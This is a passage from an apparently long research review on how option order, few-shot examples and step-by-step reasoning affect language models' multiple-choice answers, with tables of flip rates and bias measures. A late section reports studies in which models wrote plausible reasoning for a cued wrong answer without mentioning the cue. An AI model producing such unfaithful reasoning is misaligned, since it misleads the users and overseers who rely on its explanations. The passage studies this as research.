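| Abstract algebra | 53.0 | 51.0 | 47.0 | 44.0 | 70.0 | 69.0 | 64.0 | 66.0 |
| High school chemistry | 41.8 | 41.9 | 36.9 | 43.9 | 66.5 | 70.0 | 62.6 | 58.6 |
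| Professional law | 24.8 | 23.0 | 21.6 | 25.2 | 50.6 | 52.4 | 46.0 | 49.7 |
| Average | 31.1 | 28.8 | 26.3 | 27.9 | 60.9 | 62.2 | 56.6 | 57.0 |

Five examples reduced the average gap between a model's highest and lowest scores under different option orders by about 3 points for GPT-4 and 4 points for InstructGPT. The gap widened from two examples to five in six of the ten comparisons, so adding more examples did not reliably help. With one example, InstructGPT could score anywhere from 3% to 72% on abstract algebra, depending only on the order of the options.

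Pezeshkpour and Hruschka chose the orderings separately for each question, so the gap is also the share of questions that a model gets right under some orderings and wrong under others. With five examples, this share averaged more than a quarter for GPT-4 and more than half for InstructGPT across the five sets. The flip rate over the same orderings would be at least as high, since it also counts changes from one wrong answer to another.

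Pezeshkpour and Hruschka noticed that the gap tended to shrink when accuracy improved. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, five examples raised GPT-4's accuracy from 84.3% to 86.7% and cut the gap from 22.9 to 16.1 points. But on professional law, accuracy rose from 66.1% to 70.6% and the gap stayed about the same.

### Accuracy at each letter

Zheng and colleagues tested 20 models, mostly from the Llama, Vicuna and Falcon families, with no examples in the prompt and with five. All questions in a task had the same five examples. They measured RStd, the standard deviation of accuracy across the answer letters. With examples, the average RStd on MMLU fell from 12.4 to 9.4 points, and it fell for 17 of the 20 models. On CommonsenseQA, the average fell only from 13.2 to 11.6 points, and RStd rose for nine models.

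Some of those nine also became more accurate. With five examples, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 76.1% to 79.6%, but its RStd rose from 2.2 to 4.0. For the 7B version of Vicuna v1.3, accuracy rose from 56.9% to 58.5% and RStd from 8.3 to 14.4. Examples can therefore improve a model's score while making that score depend more on the positions of the correct answers.

The direction of the bias can change too. Llama-30B was biased against C without examples but towards it with five. Zheng and colleagues found no regular pattern in these changes, even among models from the same family. They concluded that examples can reduce selection bias but can also add new biases, which mix with the model's existing ones.

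Results for newer models are also mixed. The table shows the gaps in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points, that Li and colleagues found between the best and worst letters for direct answers.

| Model | Gap with no examples | Gap with five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 15.3 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 8.6 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 12.1 | 10.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.6 | 10.1 |
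| DeepSeek-V4 | 8.1 | 7.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.6 | 2.2 |

The gap narrowed for five models and widened for three. The worst case was Qwen3-1.7B, whose accuracy with five examples dropped by 56.9 points when the correct answers moved from A to B. A much larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2 (685 billion parameters), had the smallest gap without examples, but five examples widened it from 1.6 to 10.1 points. The examples made little difference for DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.2.

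Li and colleagues suspect that some answer letters appear more often than others in their examples, which could explain the wider gaps. But they also warn in their conclusion that an even distribution may make the bias worse in models with fewer than a trillion parameters. They compared no examples with only one set of five, so we can't tell from their results whether balancing the letters would reduce the bias or increase it.

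### Shuffled options in GPT-4o

In *The Order Effect*, Guan, Roosta and colleagues (2025) tested two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They ran each set of questions in its original order and in a random order, with and without examples. For MMLU and MedMCQA (medical exam questions), each prompt with examples had five. The table gives the F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

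| Questions | Model | No examples, original | No examples, shuffled | Five examples, original | Five examples, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| MMLU | GPT-4o mini | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| MedMCQA | GPT-4o | 0.768 | 0.762 | 0.758 | 0.757 |
| MedMCQA | GPT-4o mini | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.64 |

On MMLU, shuffling the answer options lowered GPT-4o mini's score only when it had no examples, and GPT-4o's score only when it had five. On MedMCQA, examples didn't change the drop for GPT-4o mini and reduced an already tiny drop for GPT-4o. Guan and colleagues call the MMLU results inconclusive.

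Total scores also can't tell us whether the examples reduced the number of flips, because gains and losses on individual questions cancel out.

Guan and colleagues also used an unusual prompt layout. In the few-shot prompts they print, the examples come after the test question, and the MedMCQA prompt includes a note that the examples are not necessarily relevant. Putting the examples before the question, as is usual, might have a different effect.

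Examples didn't clearly help with longer texts either. In one task, the models chose which of two long answers a person would prefer. Swapping the answers lowered GPT-4o mini's F1 score from 0.56 to 0.51 without examples and from 0.55 to 0.48 with three. GPT-4o's drop was slightly smaller with examples, 0.02 instead of 0.03. In another task, the models looked for the most relevant of up to ten passages, and shuffling the passages lowered each model's score about as much with examples as without. Guan and colleagues suspect that examples can do harm by making an already long prompt longer.

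They also mention, without giving figures, that when the correct answer was always in the same position, the models picked up on the pattern and it affected their later answers.

### Biases that come from the examples

Researchers had already found that models copy patterns from examples in tasks without lettered options. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) studied GPT-2 and GPT-3 on tasks such as labelling film reviews as positive or negative. With four examples in the prompt, just reordering them could move the accuracy of a small version of GPT-3 from 54.3% to 93.4%. With 16 examples, accuracy still varied a lot depending on which examples the prompt contained.

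Zhao and colleagues traced this instability to three biases. The first is majority-label bias, which means the model tends to give the answer that appears most often in the examples. On a task with 14 topic labels, average accuracy fell from 36.0% with no examples to 25.9% with one, because the model often repeated that example's label.

Recency bias, a tendency to repeat answers from near the end of the prompt, can outweigh the influence of the most common answer in the examples. When three positive example reviews came first and one negative one came last, the model labelled nearly 90% of the test reviews negative, although half were positive.

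Common-token bias makes a model favour answers that were common in its training text. On the topic task, GPT-3 predicted "book" 11 times as often as "artist", although both topics were equally common in the test. This bias adds to the other two biases but doesn't come from the examples.

In these tasks, each label has a fixed meaning, so a bias towards "negative" makes a model misjudge positive reviews but doesn't make its answer depend on the order of a list. In a multiple-choice test, however, a letter refers to whichever option is next to it. If the examples bias a model towards C, they favour a different option after a reordering, so the model's answer can change.

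This could explain why llama-30B switched to favouring C, but Zheng and colleagues did not test whether the letters of the examples caused the switch. They found that an estimate of a model's letter bias from one subject area transferred slightly less well to others when prompts contained examples. They had expected this, because the examples differed between subjects.

### Correcting for the bias

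Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. The name refers to zeroing an instrument such as a scale, and not to the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. The method keeps the examples in the prompt but replaces the test input with something that has no content, such as "N/A". An unbiased model should then find all labels equally probable. Any difference between them is an estimate of the bias, and dividing by it gives a corrected score:

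corrected score of a label = its probability for the real input ÷ its probability for the content-free input

In one of their prompts, a negative example comes first and a positive one second. With "N/A" as the review to be labelled, GPT-3 gave "positive" a probability of 0.618, which leaves 0.382 for "negative". Suppose that a real review then gets 0.58 for "positive" and 0.42 for "negative". The corrected scores are

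positive: 0.58 ÷ 0.618 = 0.94

negative: 0.42 ÷ 0.382 = 1.10

The answer changes from positive to negative. With this prompt, a review counts as positive only if its probability is above 0.618 instead of 0.5.

Zhao and colleagues write the correction as q = softmax(Wp + b), where p is the list of original probabilities, W is a diagonal matrix containing 1 divided by each content-free probability, and b is zero. The softmax function turns the scores back into probabilities without changing their ranking, so the chosen answer is the one with the highest original probability relative to its content-free probability. They averaged the content-free probabilities over three inputs: "N/A", an empty string and a mask token.

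The correction raised average accuracy by up to 30 percentage points and made accuracy vary less between prompts. But it depends on the content-free input revealing the same bias that affects real inputs, which it doesn't always do. According to the survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023), later researchers replaced "N/A" with random words from the task's texts, but both versions are limited in multi-sentence tasks when they estimate the bias inaccurately. Ok and colleagues also note that content-free estimates can make results worse.

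Correcting for the average bias may leave many flips, even if the bias is estimated accurately. When Ok and colleagues divided letter probabilities by a prior estimated from reordered questions, the flips became more evenly spread over the letters, but the flip rate hardly changed.

### A medical model that chose A

The most striking case of examples doing harm comes from MedGemma, a family of open medical models from Google. *When Chain-of-Thought Backfires* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) tested the 4-billion-parameter version with five prompts on 4,183 questions from MedMCQA. In the table, "recalculated bias" is the result of applying the paper's formula for position bias to its published letter shares.

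| Prompt | Accuracy | Share of answers that were A | Reported position bias | Recalculated bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples, direct answer | 47.6% | 45.9% | 0.137 | 0.069 |
| No examples, reasoning | 41.9% | 52.3% | 0.275 | 0.101 |
| Three examples, direct answer | 35.7% | 76.0% | 0.472 | 0.219 |
| Three examples, reasoning | 40.8% | 68.4% | 0.413 | 0.181 |
| Question and options only | 43.0% | 41.2% | 0.096 | 0.045 |

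The correct answer was A for 32.2% of the questions, and MedGemma with three examples scored only 3.5 points more than a program that always answered A would have. Asking for reasoning lowered accuracy by 5.7 points with no examples but raised it by 5.1 points with three.

The position bias is the average difference, over the four letters, between how often the model chose a letter and how often that letter was correct. For direct answers without examples, the four differences are 13.7, 3.0, 3.6 and 7.1 percentage points. Their average is 6.85 points, or 0.069, but the reported value is 0.137. The other reported values are also too high. The prompts rank the same under both calculations, and in both the three examples more than tripled the bias of direct answers.

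Sadanandan and Behzadan conclude that the model picked up false patterns from the examples, but they don't show which ones. They describe five other sets of examples that could have helped identify these patterns: a random selection, one with equal numbers of A, B, C and D answers, one matched to the medical specialty of the test question, and two with the original examples in a different order. They report no results for any of these sets. They also don't give the answer letters of the original three examples, so readers can't tell whether the model was repeating the most frequent letter, the last letter, or neither.

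When the model was asked to reason, it could write at most 256 tokens, and the software took the first valid letter in the text as the answer. In one printed response, the model begins its analysis with "A) Tuberculosis", continues to the next option and runs out of tokens. The paper counts this as a choice of A. If this happened often, some of the apparent preference for A with reasoning came from cut-off text.

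That problem shouldn't affect direct answers, which need only one letter. The software marked an answer as wrong if it found no letter in it, but this happened to fewer than 2.5% of answers under any prompt, which is far too few to explain the drop from 47.6% to 35.7%.

Reasoning turned 750 right answers into wrong ones and 512 wrong answers into right ones. In one case, the model identified organophosphate poisoning and its antidote, atropine, but kept reasoning and chose neostigmine, which would make the poisoning worse. Sadanandan and Behzadan blame such overthinking for the loss of accuracy. The token limit may also have contributed, because it left the model little room to reason.

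### MedGemma's flip rate

The position bias comes from one ordering per question, so it is not a flip rate. Sadanandan and Behzadan measured flips separately and found that reordering the options changed 59.1% of answers on average. In that test, accuracy in the original order was 47.6%, the same as for direct answers without examples, so the flip rate almost certainly comes from the prompt without examples. It therefore can't show whether examples made the model more sensitive to order.

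The 59.1% flip rate is the average of four comparisons with the original order. The model changed 57.8% of its answers after a random shuffle, 72.9% and 69.7% after two rotations, and 36.1% when only the wrong options changed places. It gave the same answer in all five orderings for 23.4% of the questions, so counting every question with at least one change would give a flip rate of 76.6%.

These figures don't fit well with another test in the same paper. Rotating the options by one place reduced accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing. But when Sadanandan and Behzadan ran 1,000 of the questions in four orderings, accuracy averaged 45.1% per ordering and varied little between them. The software may have marked some reordered answers against the original letters, which would count a correct answer as wrong if its option had moved. That is only a guess, but the 59.1% needs confirmation.

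The letter shares allow a rough estimate of how many questions would flip with examples in the prompt. Over the four cyclic rotations, a stable question puts a quarter of its answers on A, and a flipping question can put all of them there. If 76% of all answers were A and F is the flip rate, then

0.25 × (1 − F) + F ≥ 0.76

so F is at least 0.68. The same calculation for direct answers without examples, with 45.9% on A, gives at least 0.28. These are minimum values, so they don't prove that the examples increased the flip rate. They also assume that the share of A would be the same in the other rotations. It would probably be a little lower, because the original order has more correct answers at A than at any other letter. But a model that answers A to three quarters of its questions can hardly be following the content of the options in most of them.

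It is unclear how far this result extends beyond MedGemma. Guan and colleagues also used MedMCQA questions, and five examples lowered the F1 scores of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini by at most about 0.01, so the questions alone can't explain the damage. Sadanandan and Behzadan tested a larger MedGemma with 27 billion parameters in some other experiments, but they report no few-shot results for it.

How the answer is read from the model may also matter. When Sadanandan and Behzadan compared the probabilities of the four letters instead of reading the written answer, the smaller model's accuracy rose to 51.8% and its reported position bias fell to 0.013. They don't report trying this with examples in the prompt, so we don't know whether the preference for A would have disappeared in that case too.

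### Why examples help more with templates

The examples and the test question usually share a template, so what a model learns from the examples about layout and reply format also applies to the test question. The answer letters in the examples, such as C, A and C, don't indicate where the correct option is in the next question, but they may still influence the model's choice.

The earlier formula, prior times belief, shows what worked examples would have to change to reduce sensitivity to option order. Suppose a model's two leading options are heat and light. It favours heat by 1.2 to 1 based on content, and its prior favours A over B by 1.5 to 1.

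| Position of heat | Odds of heat against light | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 × 1.5 = 1.8 | heat |
| B | 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8 | light |

The model answers A in both orders, so it picks a different option each time. Worked examples can make the model reliably reply with a letter without changing the relative odds of the letters, in which case its pick still changes with the order.

If the examples instead reverse the prior to favour B by 1.5 to 1, the model answers B both times. The question still flips, so the flip rate does not change, although a test that measures only the direction of the bias would show a large change.

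The answer would become stable only if the examples brought the model's prior for one letter over the other below 1.2 to 1, or raised its preference for heat above 1.5 to 1. The examples could weaken the prior by offsetting the model's existing bias, but they could just as easily strengthen that bias. To raise the preference for heat, they would have to help with the question itself. A few solved questions on other subjects are unlikely to do this, although similar questions might. On MMLU, five examples raised the average accuracy of the 20 models in Zheng and colleagues' study by only about 3 points, from 48.1% to 51.4%.

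Zheng and colleagues' test without option letters fits this account. Scoring the options' full text instead lowered average accuracy on MMLU by 2.1 points without examples, but raised it by 1.2 points with five examples. The examples apparently taught the models to answer in this less familiar form. Removing the letters also reduced the average RStd in the five-shot prompts from 9.4 to 3.3. This drop suggests that much of the letter bias remained after five examples, though part of the drop may come from the change in how answers were scored.

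## Does step-by-step reasoning reduce sensitivity to option order and wording?

Asking a model to reason before it answers doesn't reliably make its answers more stable when the options are reordered. In a test of four small models on two benchmarks, the share of answers that changed after reordering clearly fell in two of the eight model-benchmark pairs, clearly rose in one, and stayed about the same in the rest. However, repeated runs of identical prompts suggest that reasoning does weaken the effect of order but also adds random variation, which hides the improvement. There is much less evidence on wording, but reasoned answers still vary between paraphrases of the same question.

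### Why reasoning might help, and why it might not

When a model answers immediately, its preference for an option's content and its bias towards a letter both affect its choice of a single token. In the earlier example, the model favoured heat over light by only 1.2 to 1, so a prior of 1.5 to 1 for the letter A was enough to decide the answer. If the model first writes "A radiator warms a room, so it gives off heat", the letter beside heat might become 100 times as probable as any other, and that prior would be too small to change the answer.

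This makes the answer stable only if the model reaches the same conclusion in every ordering. If it argues for heat when heat comes first and for light when light comes first, the answer flips, and the model is confident both times. That could easily happen, because the model reads the options in order before it starts to reason. When models answered immediately, Wong and colleagues could detect the choice just after the last option. A model that reasons may also form an early preference and then write an argument to justify it.

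The model still has to match its conclusion to an option's letter. This should be easy if the reasoning ends by quoting one of the options, and harder if the conclusion fits two options or none.

If reordering the options changes a model's answers mainly because the model favors certain letters, step-by-step reasoning should remove most of those changes. If the order mainly affects which content the model settles on, its answers should still change often with reasoning, although the changed answers may be spread more evenly across the letters.

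### An early test with GPT-3.5

Zheng and colleagues prompted gpt-3.5-turbo with "Let's think step by step:" and had it write out its reasoning before giving a final answer. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the option letters (RStd) fell from 5.5 to 4.5 points on MMLU and rose from 3.3 to 3.4 on ARC-Challenge. Removing the letters lowered it to 1.0 on MMLU and 0.6 on ARC-Challenge.

Zheng and colleagues also tried telling the model that the options were in random order and that it should consider them without bias. This raised RStd slightly, to 6.1 on MMLU and 3.9 on ARC-Challenge. They concluded that selection bias is inherent in the models and that simple prompting cannot fix it.

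That conclusion is rather broad for a test of one model. The reasoning also had little effect on accuracy, which went from 67.2% to 66.8% on MMLU and from 84.3% to 84.5% on ARC-Challenge, so the test is weak evidence about models that benefit from reasoning. Because Zheng and colleagues computed RStd from a single ordering, their figures don't show whether individual answers became more stable.

### Four newer models in every rotation

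Hanna and Feng measured answer flips directly by giving each model every question under all cyclic rotations of the options, at temperature 0. They tested two closed models, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and two open ones, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The questions were 1,140 from MMLU (20 from each subject) and all 1,172 from the ARC-Challenge test set.

One prompt asked for only the letter, and the other asked for brief step-by-step reasoning about which option was correct, followed by the final answer on a new line. In both conditions, software extracted the answer from the model's written text, so a difference between them can't be due to a switch from letter probabilities to written answers.

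The table gives the flip rates over these rotations.

| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3% | 13.1% | 6.1% | 3.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5% | 21.3% | 8.4% | 11.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2% | 33.8% | 14.2% | 14.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% | 31.2% |

With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini changed clearly fewer answers on both benchmarks. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed clearly more on ARC-Challenge, by 2.7 percentage points (95% interval 0.8 to 4.6). In the other five cases, the 95% interval for the difference included zero.

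The choice of benchmark affected how often answers flipped more than reasoning did. Every model flipped far less often on ARC-Challenge, which has easier school science questions, than on MMLU, whether it reasoned or not. For example, GPT-4.1 mini's direct answers flipped on 20.3% of MMLU questions and 6.1% of ARC-Challenge questions. Comparing reasoned answers on one benchmark with direct answers on another could therefore make reasoning appear to cause a difference that comes from the questions.

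Reasoning also had mixed effects on RStd. On MMLU, it clearly lowered RStd for GPT-4.1 mini, from 2.02 to 0.61 points, and for Llama-3.1-8B, which fell sharply, as described earlier. But it clearly raised RStd for Qwen2.5-7B on both benchmarks, from 2.29 to 3.59 on MMLU and from 0.89 to 2.12 on ARC-Challenge. The other four changes were within the margin of error.

The models' accuracy on the original ordering mostly improved.

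| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 89.1% | 95.8% | 96.2% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 86.8% | 94.5% | 94.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 75.3% | 89.4% | 91.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 65.6% | 77.2% | 83.6% |

With reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gained more than six points on both benchmarks, but its answers flipped about as often as without it. On MMLU, reasoning changed 193 of its answers from wrong to right and 119 from right to wrong. For Qwen2.5-7B the two effects nearly cancelled out, with 89 answers corrected and 78 made wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 gained on MMLU because the software could not read some of its answers in the direct condition and counted them as wrong. Among the readable answers, its accuracy was 87.2% both with and without reasoning.

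Hanna and Feng used a single prompt template for each method, asked for only brief reasoning, and tested only small models, so larger models or longer reasoning could give different results. Order still seems to matter in tests of more demanding reasoning. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the option order or the position of the correct answer usually changed scores by more than 5 points on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions.

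### How much of the instability is random

The flip rates above include changes that would have happened without any reordering. To estimate how many, Hanna and Feng ran the original ordering four times on 100 questions from each benchmark. Direct answers were almost perfectly repeatable, but reasoned answers were not. Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer all four times on 79 of the 100 MMLU questions with reasoning, compared with 99 when it answered directly.

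A flip rate over four rotations also compares four answers per question, so the two figures are comparable. The last two columns of the table show the flip rate minus the repeat disagreement, the correction Paruchuri and colleagues applied to their own results. Hanna and Feng do not apply this correction, but they warn that some of the flips may be random.

| Model and benchmark | Repeat disagreement, direct | Repeat disagreement, reasoning | Excess flips, direct | Excess flips, reasoning |
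|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, MMLU | 0% | 4% | 20 points | 9 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, MMLU | 3% | 12% | 20 points | 9 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU | 1% | 21% | 30 points | 13 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU | 10% | 27% | 45 points | 26 points |
| GPT-4.1 mini, ARC | 0% | 2% | 6 points | 2 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, ARC | 0% | 5% | 8 points | 6 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ARC | 0% | 8% | 14 points | 7 points |
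| Llama-3.1-8B, ARC | 1% | 7% | 29 points | 24 points |

On this measure, reasoning reduced the effect of option order in all eight cases and roughly halved it on MMLU. The raw flip rates stayed nearly the same for three of the models because random answer changes replaced those caused by option order.

These estimates are rough because each benchmark had only 100 repeated questions. A repeat disagreement of 21%, for example, has a margin of error of about 8 points. The reductions on MMLU are too large for this error to explain, but it could explain those for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama-3.1-8B on ARC-Challenge.

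Random changes would also help to explain why Llama-3.1-8B's RStd fell so far on MMLU while its flip rate stayed the same. Changes unrelated to option order favour no letter, so they add to the flip rate without making accuracy depend on where the correct option is. Qwen2.5-7B doesn't fit this pattern. Its RStd rose, so its remaining order effects must have favoured some letters more strongly than before.

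Reasoned answers are probably less repeatable because they are longer. A tiny numerical difference between two runs can change one word, and the rest of the argument may then change too. Reordering the options also disturbs the text, so some of the excess flips may be equally arbitrary rather than reflect a preference for any position. If an open model runs in a setting where repeats always agree, its repeat disagreement is zero, so all these arbitrary flips count as order effects. A study of such a model could therefore find less benefit from reasoning than the table suggests.

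The distinction matters when judging whether reasoning makes a benchmark score fairer, because random changes tend to average out over many questions, while a bias towards certain positions may not. It matters less to someone asking a single question, because the answer is about as likely to change with reasoning as without it.

### Taking a vote

Random errors can also average out within a question if the model answers it several times. Hanna and Feng took the most frequent answer across the rotations of each question, with and without reasoning. For each condition, the table shows how many percentage points more accurate this vote was than a single answer.

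| Model | MMLU, direct | MMLU, reasoning | ARC, direct | ARC, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | +0.3 | −0.2 | +0.3 | +1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +1.0 | +3.5 | +1.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.9 | +3.2 | +1.5 | +2.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +2.8 | +5.1 | +3.4 | +4.8 |

Voting helped reasoned answers more than direct ones in seven of the eight cases. Reasoning combined with voting was also the most accurate method tested in seven cases, and it raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on MMLU from 59.1% to 70.7%. The exception was GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU, where a single reasoned answer did slightly better (89.1% against 88.9%).

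This would be expected if reasoned answers contain more random errors, which a vote can correct. But Hanna and Feng did not test a vote over four answers to the same ordering, so it is unclear how much of the gain requires rotating the options. The method also needs four requests for a four-option question, each with a longer reply than a direct answer.

### Choosing the content and naming the letter

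Two other methods in the same study help locate where the order effects arise. In the first, the model saw the lettered options but had to write the text of the correct option without its letter, and software then matched this text to an option. In the second, the model received the text it had written, along with the question and options, and picked the matching letter itself. Both methods use the same written answers, so they differ only in the matching.

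In a third method, the model first answered the question without seeing any options, then was given its answer and the options and had to pick the closest one. A fourth method added step-by-step reasoning to the first answer. In both methods, Hanna and Feng kept the first answer fixed and rotated the options only in the second step, so every flip must come from matching the answer to an option.

| How the model answers | GPT-4.1 mini | Haiku 4.5 | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
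|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter only | 20.3% | 22.5% | 31.2% | 54.7% |
| Reasoning, then letter | 13.1% | 21.3% | 33.8% | 53.3% |
| Options visible, software matches the text | 16.9% | 16.0% | 29.4% | 51.6% |
| Options visible, model matches the text | 16.8% | 20.6% | 31.8% | 53.8% |
| Options hidden, short answer, model matches | 12.6% | 16.5% | 31.8% | 49.4% |
| Options hidden, reasoning, model matches | 11.0% | 14.9% | 31.8% | 47.1% |

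These are flip rates on MMLU. The third row suggests that most flips do not come from naming the letter. When the models did not have to produce a letter, their answers flipped nearly as often as when they answered directly with one, except that the flip rate dropped moderately for the two closed models. Having the model then match its own text to a letter changed the flip rate by −0.2 to +4.3 points, which is small compared with the total.

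For these models, then, the order of the options mostly affects which content they choose. That may be why reasoning doesn't remove the flips. The model gives its letter later, but it has still read the options in a particular order before it starts reasoning.

An answer written without seeing the options often doesn't exactly match any of them. The model then has to choose the closest option, and the order can influence that choice just as it influenced the original one. This can explain why the last two rows seem to point the other way, with the letters changing on up to half of the questions even though the answers stayed fixed. Matching is much more reliable when the answer is copied from an option.

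Hiding the options during the reasoning can also make a model less consistent and less accurate. On ARC-Challenge, Qwen2.5-7B flipped on 26.6% of the questions with this method, up from 14.2% for direct answers, and its accuracy fell from 89.4% to 80.7%. GPT-4.1 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost about two points of accuracy on the same benchmark. Some school science questions are hard to answer without seeing the options.

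Two problems limit these comparisons. Llama-3.1-8B ran on one service for the methods in the first two rows and on another for those in the last four, and Hanna and Feng could not verify that both services ran the model identically. The software also failed to match Qwen2.5-7B's text to an option on 219 of the 1,140 MMLU questions, so its flip rate there is less comparable with the others.

### A larger set of open models

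Ok and colleagues also tested reasoning on 11 of their 12 benchmarks. They replaced the closing "Answer:" with a request to think step by step and then state the answer. In another test, they put the same five worked examples in the prompt for every model and ordering, and read the answer from the letter probabilities. For both tests, they report how much the flip rate and the positional skew each contribute to the differences between models and benchmarks, but not the flip rates themselves.

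Taking logarithms turns the product in their earlier relation into a sum:

log(standard deviation of letter shares) = log(flip rate) + log(positional skew)

Across all combinations of model and benchmark, the variance of the left side is therefore the sum of the two terms' variances plus twice their covariance. Dividing each of these three parts by the total gives its share.

For combinations tested in several ways, the positional skew accounted for 30% of the variance when the models reasoned before answering. It accounted for 21% when they answered directly, and also when answers were read from letter probabilities, with or without five examples. The intervals for reasoning (20% to 40%) and for letter probabilities without examples (17% to 26%) overlap, so the difference may be due to chance.

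With reasoning, models still vary in how often they flip and in how unevenly the flipping answers are spread across the letters. In every setting, this skew tended to be smaller where accuracy was higher. But we can't tell from these shares of variance whether reasoning reduces flips, because halving every flip rate would lower each logarithm by the same amount and leave all the variances unchanged.

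### Paraphrases and swapped answers

A study of GPT-3.5 shows that reasoned answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question. Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each of 600 questions and checked by hand that the correct answer stayed the same. The model reasoned once about each version, and they calculated the entropy of its answers:

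entropy = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the ten versions that received a given answer, and the sum is over the different answers. The entropy is 0 bits if the model always gives the same answer, 0.47 bits if one version gets a different answer from the other nine, and 1 bit if the answers split evenly between two options.

GPT-3.5 had an entropy of 1.01 bits, so its answers varied about as much as an even split between two options. GPT-4's answers varied somewhat less, with an entropy of 0.76 bits. Rewording a question changes more than switching its template does, and some paraphrases may have made a question easier or harder to understand. Still, a model that reasoned only from the meaning of the question should have been much more consistent.

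Chua and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 reason before judging which of two replies to a prompt was better, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. When they swapped the order of the replies, GPT-3.5 changed its preferred reply 51% of the time. A judge choosing at random would do so about half the time, while one that always picked the first reply would do so every time.

Both tests show that models remain quite sensitive when they reason, but neither included a condition without reasoning, so we can't tell whether reasoning reduces or increases sensitivity. Zheng and colleagues tested other label styles only without reasoning, and Hanna and Feng used only one template per method, so neither study shows whether reasoning changes sensitivity to labels or templates.

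The results for option order don't show whether reasoning makes models less sensitive to the prompt template. It might, because it gives a model more chances to interpret a question with unusual punctuation. But it also makes the reply longer and less predictable, so a small change in the prompt could lead the model to reason differently.

### Reasoning that follows the examples

Patterns in the answers to worked examples can mislead a model even when it reasons step by step. Chua and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Turpin and colleagues (2023) in which the correct answer to every example was A. On a new question, models tended to write reasoning that justified the answer A, so the reasoning supported the letter bias instead of overriding it.

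If a model is biased towards option A, reordering the options changes which answer the bias favours, as it does with direct answers, and the model may then produce reasoning that supports that answer. The MedGemma results from Sadanandan and Behzadan are compatible with this. When the model reasoned after three examples, it still chose A for most questions, though cut-off replies may account for part of that.

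Chua and colleagues tested other patterns on GPT-3.5, which reasoned step by step in every case. In one test, each example had a black square beside the correct option, and the test question had a square beside a wrong one. The model chose that wrong option 52 percentage points more often than it did without the squares. In another test, the prompt included the test question itself as a worked example with a wrong answer, along with a warning that some labels might be incorrect. The model chose that wrong answer 36 percentage points more often as a result.

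The written reasoning often gave no sign of the influence. On a question about what was most likely to produce stronger economic growth, the correct option was investment tax credits, but GPT-3.5 chose a falling stock of capital goods after seeing an example with the wrong label. Its reasoning was that a falling stock can mean that businesses are investing in newer and more efficient technology. Chua and colleagues read the model's reasoning on MMLU questions with misleading cues and judged that 27.2% of all the responses supported the suggested wrong answer with an internally consistent argument.

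These examples change more than the format, because the squares and wrong labels appear to carry information about the answer. A person might well follow the pattern of squares too. Still, the results show that step-by-step reasoning doesn't guarantee that a model will assess the options independently. It can choose its answer from a cue and then produce a reasonable argument for it.

Chua and colleagues tried to train this tendency out of GPT-3.5. They had the model reason about ordinary questions, then trained it to produce the same reasoning when a user suggested an answer. This greatly reduced the effect of suggested answers, and with the squares, the increase in wrong answers fell from 52 to 21 points. But it had almost no effect on the judging test, where swapping the two replies still changed the verdict 49% of the time. It also didn't make answers more consistent across paraphrases.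 Chua and colleagues suggest that position bias is harder to train away because the prompt contains no misleading text for the model to learn to ignore.

Later models trained specifically for reasoning still follow such cues, though less often. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 and reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemini families on MMLU questions. Cues such as the black squares, an incorrectly labelled example or a professor's opinion generally changed 10% to 30% of their answers, compared with 1% to 5% from random variation and minor changes to the prompt. When the squares changed their answer, the reasoning models mentioned them as a reason in 17% to 35% of cases, compared with 3% for the best model without such training. Chua and Evans did not test examples whose answer is always A, so the effect of that pattern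 on reasoning models remains unclear.

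## Do models trained to reason still depend on answer format?

Models trained to reason still change some answers when the order of the options changes, but the strongest recent ones change almost as many when given the same prompt again. On difficult questions, reordering adds only a few percentage points to the share of questions with a changed answer. Small models that learned to reason by imitating a larger one change far more answers, and much of that variation also seems random. Nearly all of this evidence is about option order, with little on templates and almost none on labels.

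### Shuffled options on a law school test

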